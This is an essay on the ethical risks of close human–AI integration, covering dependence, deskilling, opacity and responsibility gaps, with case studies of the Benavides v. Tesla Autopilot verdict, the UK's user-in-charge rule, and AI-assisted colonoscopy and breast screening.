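# Ethical risks of closer integration between humans and AI systems

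## How people and AI systems become integrated, and how that creates ethical risk

Human–AI integration, or coupling, is the degree to which a person and an AI system shape each other's actions, and how much their shared task suffers if either drops out. A translator who works all day in a program that proposes each sentence and adapts to her corrections is closely integrated with it, while someone who checks an AI weather forecast before a picnic is hardly integrated at all. People now drive, study, diagnose illness and write with AI systems, and the closer the integration, the harder it is to separate what the person did from what the system did.

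Closer integration between people and AI systems raises ethical concerns for three main reasons: people come to depend on the system, they cannot see how it reaches its outputs, and responsibility for the results moves away from those who have control. All three problems predate today's AI. Researchers were already describing people's dependence on automated systems in industrial control rooms in the early 1980s.

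### Degrees and forms of integration

Four questions give a rough measure of integration: how often the person uses the system, how much of its output they accept unchecked, whether the person and the system influence each other, and what the person loses when the system is unavailable. The answers can vary independently. A commuter may follow a navigation app every morning and still know the way without it, while a pilot may rarely use an emergency system but be unable to cope without it. Philosophers have proposed longer lists. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) reviews one by Richard Heersmink that also covers how closely a tool fits a particular user and how much it transforms that user's thinking.

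Integration also varies in how the person and the system divide the work. In an advice arrangement, the system recommends and the person acts. For example, a chat assistant might suggest how to word a complaint. Under shared control, the person's commands and the system's predictions jointly determine the action, as when a driver steers while the car corrects its position in the lane. Under delegation, the person sets a goal and an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, does the rest with little further instruction. Devices in the body, such as an implant that turns brain signals into speech, can work in any of these ways, but their users cannot easily remove them. In practice, one arrangement often turns into another, as when people stop checking a system's advice and so effectively delegate the decision to it.

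### Is the system part of the mind?

The best-known philosophical account of close coupling predates all of these products. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They began with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit a slot. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape instead, most people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

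Their other example concerns belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the entry helps explain his actions in the same way her memory helps explain hers. The case is persuasive because Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that belief requires this.

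An AI assistant can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, because much of what it produces is new to its user. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of anyone's mind, except perhaps that of a user who was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now fits many people.

In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and Vold applied the idea to AI in *AI Extenders*. They defined a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that improves a person's thinking through close coupling, and whose removal leaves the person thinking no better than before, or worse. Suppose a translator scores 60 on a test unaided and 80 with an AI system. If she later scores 60 without the system, she has lost the benefit it gave her, but if she scores 50, her own ability has atrophied as well.

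Hernández-Orallo and Vold also used translation to distinguish extension from externalisation and internalisation. A person who gives a text to a machine and takes back the finished translation has externalised the work. A person who studies the machine's output until she can produce such sentences herself has internalised the work and no longer needs the machine. Extension lies between the two. She works with the system throughout, choosing what to give it and correcting output that makes no sense, and together they can translate better than either could alone.

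Otto's notebook, however, changes only when he changes it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during play. Play that feels effortless with an ordinary racket is a fair sign that the player controls the stroke, but the player may have the same feeling while the smart racket predicts and alters it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material, raises the same problem across a much wider range of activities, so a user's sense that a tool has become "part of me" is weak evidence that the user is in control.

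Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that such aids are not part of the mind. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells, for example, drive muscles without being part of them. Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking must involve states that have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only by social convention. They add that, on present evidence, brains process information by different principles from the tools people use.

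The objection defeats any argument that something is part of the mind just because it is closely coupled to it. It is less clear whether the objection defeats Clark and Chalmers, because they base their argument on the role the notebook plays in Otto's life, and because Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

Much ethical work can proceed without settling whether a tool can be part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find his way. If the notebook is part of his mind, stealing it may have the same moral significance as attacking his person, as Clark and Chalmers themselves suggested. If it is only a tool, the theft still leaves him unable to find his way. The same holds for a company that withdraws or quietly alters an AI system its users rely on. Settling the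 philosophical question would help determine how serious the wrong is and what kind of protection the law should give, but it isn't needed to establish whether users have lost an ability, whether they could tell that the output had changed, or who owes them an answer.

### What makes a risk ethical

A system can be risky without anyone acting wrongly, so "ethical risk" needs its own definition. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) defines it as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause stakeholders to fail in one or more of their ethical responsibilities towards other stakeholders. Stakeholders are people who affect the system or are affected by it, including those who never use it. The definition covers wrongs that happen to do no damage, such as when a reckless driver wrongs the people on the road without hitting anyone.

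Douglas and colleagues ask who makes the decisions about a risk, who benefits and who bears it. When these are different people, those who bear the risk depend on those who decide. This dependence can vary widely within a single system, such as a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi). The passenger depends on the company but chose to get in, and the company answers to its passengers. A pedestrian on the same street didn't choose to take part and, apart from campaigning for a ban, can do little about how the company runs its cars. Douglas and colleagues treat the company's power over the pedestrian as domination unless effective rules and obligations restrain it.

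The definition does not specify what people's responsibilities are in a given case, and people often disagree about this. It is useful because it draws attention beyond the machine to what people owe one another when AI is involved. Dependence, opacity and unclear responsibility each make people more likely to fail to meet these obligations.

### Dependence

A person or organisation depends on a system when they would do worse, or could not go on, without it. Dependence is often harmless, as with spectacles. One harmful form is overreliance, which means following an AI output when one's own judgement or other evidence would have been better. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. For example, a writer may accept a spell-checker's wrong correction, or miss a misspelling because the program did not mark it.

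A highly skilled person can make both errors on the first day of using a system. Deskilling, the loss of unassisted ability, develops only after a period of working with it. The errors and deskilling can occur separately, and an organisation can depend on a system without either. For example, a firm that has dismissed its translators needs its translation software even if its remaining staff have lost no skills.

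In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to erode skill where people will need it most. She considered industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. But these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice in an emergency, when the work demands more skill than usual.

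An operator who has to take over from an automated system also lacks knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must intervene suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She called the monitor's task impossible, and it is hard to see what standard operators could use to check the computer's decisions if the owners installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

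The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned from manual control, but their successors never acquire them. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators. However, simulators cannot prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has anticipated.

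Her short argument draws on earlier studies and does not estimate how fast any profession loses its skills. The mechanism she describes requires that a human remain the backup and need a skill they no longer practice because the work is automated. Where both conditions hold, the mechanism should also apply to work other than operating valves and pumps, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

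Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, think that generative AI increases the risk because it takes over the work of explaining, weighing evidence and recommending, so users may lose the habit of judging whether a claim deserves belief. They object to unstructured delegation, in which the system takes over evaluation and nobody gives the human a new role. Deskilling itself does not alarm them, since people have always given up some skills as new tools arrived. Theirs is a position paper rather than an experiment, but the distinction between losing a skill and losing the ability to evaluate is useful. An accountant loses little by forgetting how to do long division, but one who can no longer tell when the software's total is absurd cannot catch its mistakes.

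### Opacity

Opacity is the inability of users, and often developers, to tell why a system produced a given output. It has at least three causes, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article on machine learning. A company may keep its model or data secret to protect its business. The user may lack the expertise to follow an explanation that a specialist would understand. Or the model may be so complex that even its developers, with full access to it, cannot trace the output to reasons a person could follow.

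Disclosure to an auditor can address secrecy about how an AI system works, and training can address a lack of expertise, but neither does much about the system's complexity. In a 2004 paper on responsibility, the computer scientist Andreas Matthias contrasted older expert systems with neural networks. Expert systems stored knowledge as explicit rules, such as those for finding a fault in a motor, and an engineer could read a faulty rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned across the strengths of its many connections, so engineers have to infer what it contains from how it behaves. Researchers have since learned to identify some of what networks represent, but that seldom helps a person who has a minute to decide whether to act on a system's answer.

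Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that nobody needs to know how a pen works to write well with it, and that a reliable interface is often enough. The comparison holds when the user can judge the result directly, as a writer can see the ink on the paper, but not when the output is a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, that the user has no other quick way to check. If the system is opaque, the doctor, official or driver using it then can't give reasons to the people the decision affects, though they may owe those people reasons.

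### Responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses. Something is causally responsible for an event if it brought the event about, as when a storm damages a roof. Moral responsibility requires more than causation. According to Douglas and colleagues, a person deserves blame for an action only if they are capable of moral reasoning, caused the event, acted freely, knew the likely effects, and did something wrong. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay damages or face punishment, and the law can require payment from someone who deserves no blame. Douglas and colleagues assume that AI systems have at most causal responsibility.

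Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines break the usual link between control and blame. He held that an operating manual transfers control of a device from its maker to its user by specifying what the device will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns down the house in ordinary use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. In one example of a learning machine, a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building chose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift has changed its own settings since installation and a machine that learns by trial and error will necessarily make some errors. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control over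 a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

A model that stops learning before release raises much the same difficulty, because its developers choose the training data but cannot foresee every output.

One reply is that designers and deployers remain answerable for what they did control. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Douglas and colleagues go further. They argue that developers decide which precautions to take and can restrict what a system may do, for instance by barring a robotaxi from ignoring traffic signs. Developers also owe an explanation when something goes wrong, whether or not they deserve blame. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, its developer is blameworthy only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and failed to use effective means of prevention.

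On this view, the responsibility gap is limited to harms that occur even though everyone took proper care. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own example of a remote-controlled vehicle lost in a Martian sandstorm gives this some support, since society absorbs the cost of such accidents. The argument is harder to accept when a company profits from a technology that injures a bystander.

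Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. A human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over serves as a "moral crumple zone", and Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned that companies might attach people to machines specifically to avoid rules on autonomous systems. These risks have led to calls for meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to human reasons and its actions to be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility.

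### How the three sources reinforce each other

A hypothetical housing office buys an AI system that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. For the first few months, the clerk also reads every request, but she gradually stops because the ranking seems sensible. Her successor has never sorted requests by hand. Then the supplier updates the model, and it starts to rank complaints about damp lower. The new clerk sees only a score without reasons and lacks the experience to notice that the order is odd, so a child with asthma spends the winter in a mouldy bedroom.

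When the family complains, the clerk points to the ranking, the manager says the clerk could have overruled it, and the supplier says the scores were only advice. Since none of them expects to bear the consequences, none has much reason to pay for a monthly manual check, which would have kept the clerk in practice and exposed the change in the model. The family depends on all three, but never used the system and may not know it exists.

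## A fatal Autopilot crash: dividing blame between driver and manufacturer

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla's Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Six years later, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%.

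Like many drivers now, McGee was responsible for supervising software that handles most of the driving well. The lawsuit over the crash, Benavides v. Tesla, was largely about how much of the blame belongs to the company that designed this task when a driver does it badly.

### How the crash happened

Autopilot in McGee's 2019 Model S had two main functions. Traffic Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and kept a safe distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in the middle of its lane. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency brakes. Such systems are Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which the industry uses. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for what the car does. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching until the car signals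 them to take over.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely accepted before the trial. McGee had owned the car for about three months and had bought it partly to ease his 100-mile drive home from Boca Raton. The last stretch, Card Sound Road, is a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where drivers often stop on the roadside. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62. About a minute before the crash, a visual alert warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator, but Autosteer stayed on.

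Then he dropped the phone. While he was reaching for it, the car's sensors detected a stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but no warning sounded and the emergency brakes did not engage. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was roughly 46 metres from the Tahoe. The impact drove the Tahoe into Benavides and Angulo.

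The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes as well as the cruise control. They agreed that McGee never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that pressure. McGee also accepted that if he had been looking, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 miles per hour.

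McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that driving safely was his responsibility. He also testified that he expected it to help him avoid collisions and that, faced with a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". A driver can accept responsibility for driving safely and still expect the car to save him from his worst mistakes. That expectation gives him less reason to resist reaching for a dropped phone.

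### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

Partial automation does most of the driving and leaves the driver to monitor it. Bainbridge's control-room operators had a similar job, and she doubted that anyone could do it well for long. In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on this kind of monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. They noticed far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they did it well in both conditions. So monitoring suffers when a system is steadily reliable and the person has something else to attend to, as when a driver uses a phone on a familiar road.

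Experience then makes the habit worse. Each time a driver looks away for five seconds on an empty road and nothing happens, they grow more confident that looking away is safe, even though the road may not be empty the next time. Drivers would probably stay more alert with a worse system that drifted out of its lane every ten minutes.

Tesla monitored McGee by checking whether his hands were on the wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout", which locked him out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and re-engaged Autopilot. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his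 use of Autopilot.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not reply. Years after the Key Largo crash, the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that Autopilot took a high degree of control over the car but had weak controls on its use, which invited drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them attentive.

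### The evidence at trial

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads unsuited to it, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and did not make the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

There was strong evidence that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not meant for. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could engage it on Card Sound Road. The car could evidently detect that this was a different kind of road, because its cruise control applied a lower speed limit there.

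The plaintiffs also cited Tesla's marketing. Tesla had stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the car's radar would detect any large, dense object in its path, even "an alien spaceship". He added that with Autosteer on, the car would probably be able to brake to a stop. McGee believed something close to this. NHTSA later called the name "Autopilot" misleading and noted that other carmakers generally preferred words such as "assist".

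However, there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, although he had probably watched another video in which Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded before the trial that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, which is worrying if they act on that belief at motorway speed. The marketing is better evidence of what Tesla encouraged people to believe than of why McGee reached for his phone.

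Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported the verdict on 1 August 2025. McGee had already settled a separate case with the plaintiffs and so was not a defendant. Marquette Law School's commentary, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, interprets the verdict as a sign that the jurors accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and weak monitoring.

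Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

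### What Tesla has to pay

According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. These are compensatory damages, meant to make up for the harm. Tesla owes only its 33% share, which is $42.57 million. It does not have to cover the remaining $86.43 million, which corresponds to McGee's share.

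The jury then ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

Most of the money therefore depends on the punitive award. Florida law generally caps such awards at three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million and leaves the award intact. Tesla and its supporters would use Tesla's share, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its share of the compensatory damages, and that Florida law allows none.

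| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | none | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | none | none | none |

Tesla has also asked for a cut in the compensatory damages, which would bring its share down to about $23 million.

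*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) illustrates the dispute with the example of a company that is 1% to blame for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation but, on Judge Bloom's reading, could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. The example is a fair objection to tying punishment to harm that someone else mostly caused. But punitive damages are supposed to reflect how badly a defendant behaved, and a reckless driver's involvement does not make the company's conduct any better.

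### The case for Tesla

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the technology available when the product was made, and Tesla said its car matched or beat the industry on all three points. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing (software that confined the feature to approved roads). It also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Autopilot did not. Only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver.

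Emergency brakes in 2019 were built to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. Tesla's car detected it only through a "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and could not brake or steer. Making cars brake for objects outside their lane would have made them stop suddenly for imaginary hazards, which can also cause crashes. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of that year and reported that none could have avoided the collision.

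As for the cause, McGee was holding the accelerator down, had driven the road dozens of times and had always braked for that stop sign himself. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching. Distracted drivers crashed long before Autopilot existed, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. Tesla also complained that the jury had heard too much about Musk, other accidents and the company's handling of crash data.

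Tesla's supporters worry most about the verdict's effect on other products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needs geofencing and driver-facing cameras, only that a car with Autopilot does. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving out driver assistance, even if the feature would save lives. In its brief, the Chamber warned that jurors judge old designs with hindsight, because safety features that were rare a few years earlier soon look like common sense. It also argued that nobody needs to be warned against speeding past a stop sign while groping for a phone, and that people learn to ignore warnings when obvious ones pile up. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that punitive damages are for wrongdoing, and that the jury had put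 most of the responsibility on the driver. In 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, which Tesla considers almost identical.

Tesla's case is persuasive on the emergency brakes. One of the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that no Level 2 car of 2019 could have stopped at the sign by itself, and it is hard to call a car defective for lacking something nobody had built. Tesla's defence is weaker on driver monitoring. It argued that McGee was in control because sensors registered his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. But he spent part of that time looking for his phone, so the readings were poor evidence that he was paying attention. Tesla had also logged 23 strikeouts, enough to know without a camera that the driver was misusing its product.

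It is uncertain whether a stricter lockout would have saved Benavides. Cummings thought that if a later recall of Autopilot had already been in place, McGee would "probably" have been suspended from the system before the day of the crash, but she conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot. Autosteer plausibly made a difference by keeping McGee's car in its lane. In an ordinary car, a driver who bends down to the floor soon feels the car drift and has to look up.

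The argument about innovation also has some force, especially against very large and unpredictable awards. But a feature can save lives overall and still need a cheap safeguard that its maker left out. Tesla also complains about the data evidence, but Electrek, an outlet critical of the company, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

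### Was McGee a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled protects the technology's reputation in the same way. This can happen without anyone planning it.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much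 water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about trouble with the blocked pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running, and workers had cut corners on valve tests to save the company money. Even so, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a presidential commission that had found systemic problems still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

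McGee fits this pattern only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island were watching instruments that gave misleading readings, whereas McGee only had to look through the windscreen. He had also chosen to override the software's speed limit. The jury assigned him most of the responsibility, and Elish's concept gives no reason to think that was a mistake, because it concerns people blamed for things they could not control.

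It describes Tesla's legal argument better than it describes the verdict. If the jury had accepted that McGee was the sole cause, none of the design decisions behind the 23 strikeouts would have counted as a cause of the crash. That argument is easy to make about Level 2 systems because their terms of use make the driver responsible for everything in advance, including lapses of attention that the system itself makes more likely.

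The case is also unusual because the victims were bystanders. As Marquette Law School notes, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, and in most states a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla. If McGee had died instead of Benavides, Tesla could have owed his family nothing under the same division of blame. Drivers are thus most likely to become crumple zones in crashes that injure only them.

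### When it is fair to blame the operator

An operator deserves blame to the extent that they could control what happened, knew what the situation required, and had a real opportunity to act. McGee meets all three conditions. He could brake and steer. He knew that stopping at the sign was his job, even if he overestimated the car's ability to save him. He had 11 seconds in which a glance at the road would have been enough. His false belief about parked cars reduces his blame somewhat, but he had no reason to think it was safe to drive without looking.

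Slightly different facts would change the verdict. If Autosteer had suddenly swerved off a straight road and left an attentive driver half a second to react, it would be unfair to blame him. He would have had his hands on the wheel and full legal responsibility, but no chance to prevent the crash. A crash in Texas that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home is closer to the opposite extreme. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This suggests the driver had control of the car, but it doesn't explain why he or she pressed the pedal.

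The same conditions apply to manufacturers, but over a longer period. In the last five seconds, as both sides agreed, McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Over the previous three months, Tesla controlled the software, had a record of his behaviour, and had many chances to suspend his access. Both could foresee the danger, so this was not a responsibility gap, in which nobody could have predicted or controlled the outcome. These facts support blaming both, and McGee more, but they can't justify setting his share at 67% rather than 55% or 80%.

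### The UK's "user-in-charge"

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach, basing liability on whether anyone needs to watch the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and loses this protection after failing to respond in time to the car's signal to take over.

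This immunity covers criminal offences. For compensation, an earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to spend years proving a design defect before they are paid.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of self-driving taxis from spring 2026. On that timetable, private drivers will not be able to rely on the immunity before late 2027.

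The Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so it could not have qualified for authorisation, and he would still legally have been an ordinary driver. Tesla's marketing might have been a bigger problem for the company, because the Act makes it an offence to promote an unauthorised car in ways likely to make people think it can drive itself unmonitored.

The British rule is fairer than Level 2 to people who use authorised cars, because it doesn't punish them for failing to monitor the system, a task people do badly. But it gives companies a reason to stop just short of authorisation and sell ever more capable systems that leave the driver liable. Taking over also remains a problem, because a user-in-charge who has been reading for an hour may have only a short time to work out what is happening on the road before the law treats them as the driver again.

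## AI in colonoscopy and breast screening: do doctors lose skill or defer to errors?

A doctor who screens for cancer with AI looks at the same images as the software and decides what to do about each finding, whereas a driver using Autopilot hands over the task. Researchers can also count the results of screening, so they can measure whether doctors find more with AI, whether doctors find less without it once they are used to it, and whether they follow it when it is wrong.

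Randomised trials show that doctors find more with AI. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as detection without AI fell in a Polish study but a Norwegian one found no significant drop. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong AI suggestions, though the experimenters made the AI wrong far more often than real screening systems are.

### How the software marks polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas helps prevent cancer.

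A colonoscopy camera produces 25 to 30 images a second, or about 50,000 in an examination, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. Computer-aided detection runs each image through a neural network trained on videos of confirmed polyps. *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained on videos of 2,684 such polyps. When the network detects a likely polyp, the software draws a green box around it on the live video, with a delay too short to notice. The endoscopist then decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can't help with polyps that the camera never shows, such as those hidden behind a fold.

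The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. But the rate counts a patient with five adenomas the same as a patient with one, and it depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. A clinic's rate can therefore fall because its patients have changed, even if its doctors are just as skilled.

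### What AI adds

Repici and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to colonoscopy with or without AI. The same six experienced endoscopists did both kinds. They found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. They did not remove harmless tissue significantly more often with AI.

The gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and nobody yet knows how many cancer deaths it will prevent. Many observational studies of everyday practice have found no improvement. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, warns that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a largely harmless kind, which adds procedures and laboratory costs. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert bodies have drawn different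 conclusions from largely the same evidence. The European endoscopy society recommends the software, a guideline from the *British Medical Journal* recommends against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation.

The evidence from breast screening is stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but the radiologists were told to read each case before turning on the marks.

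Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44% fewer readings, with no significant increase in false alarms.

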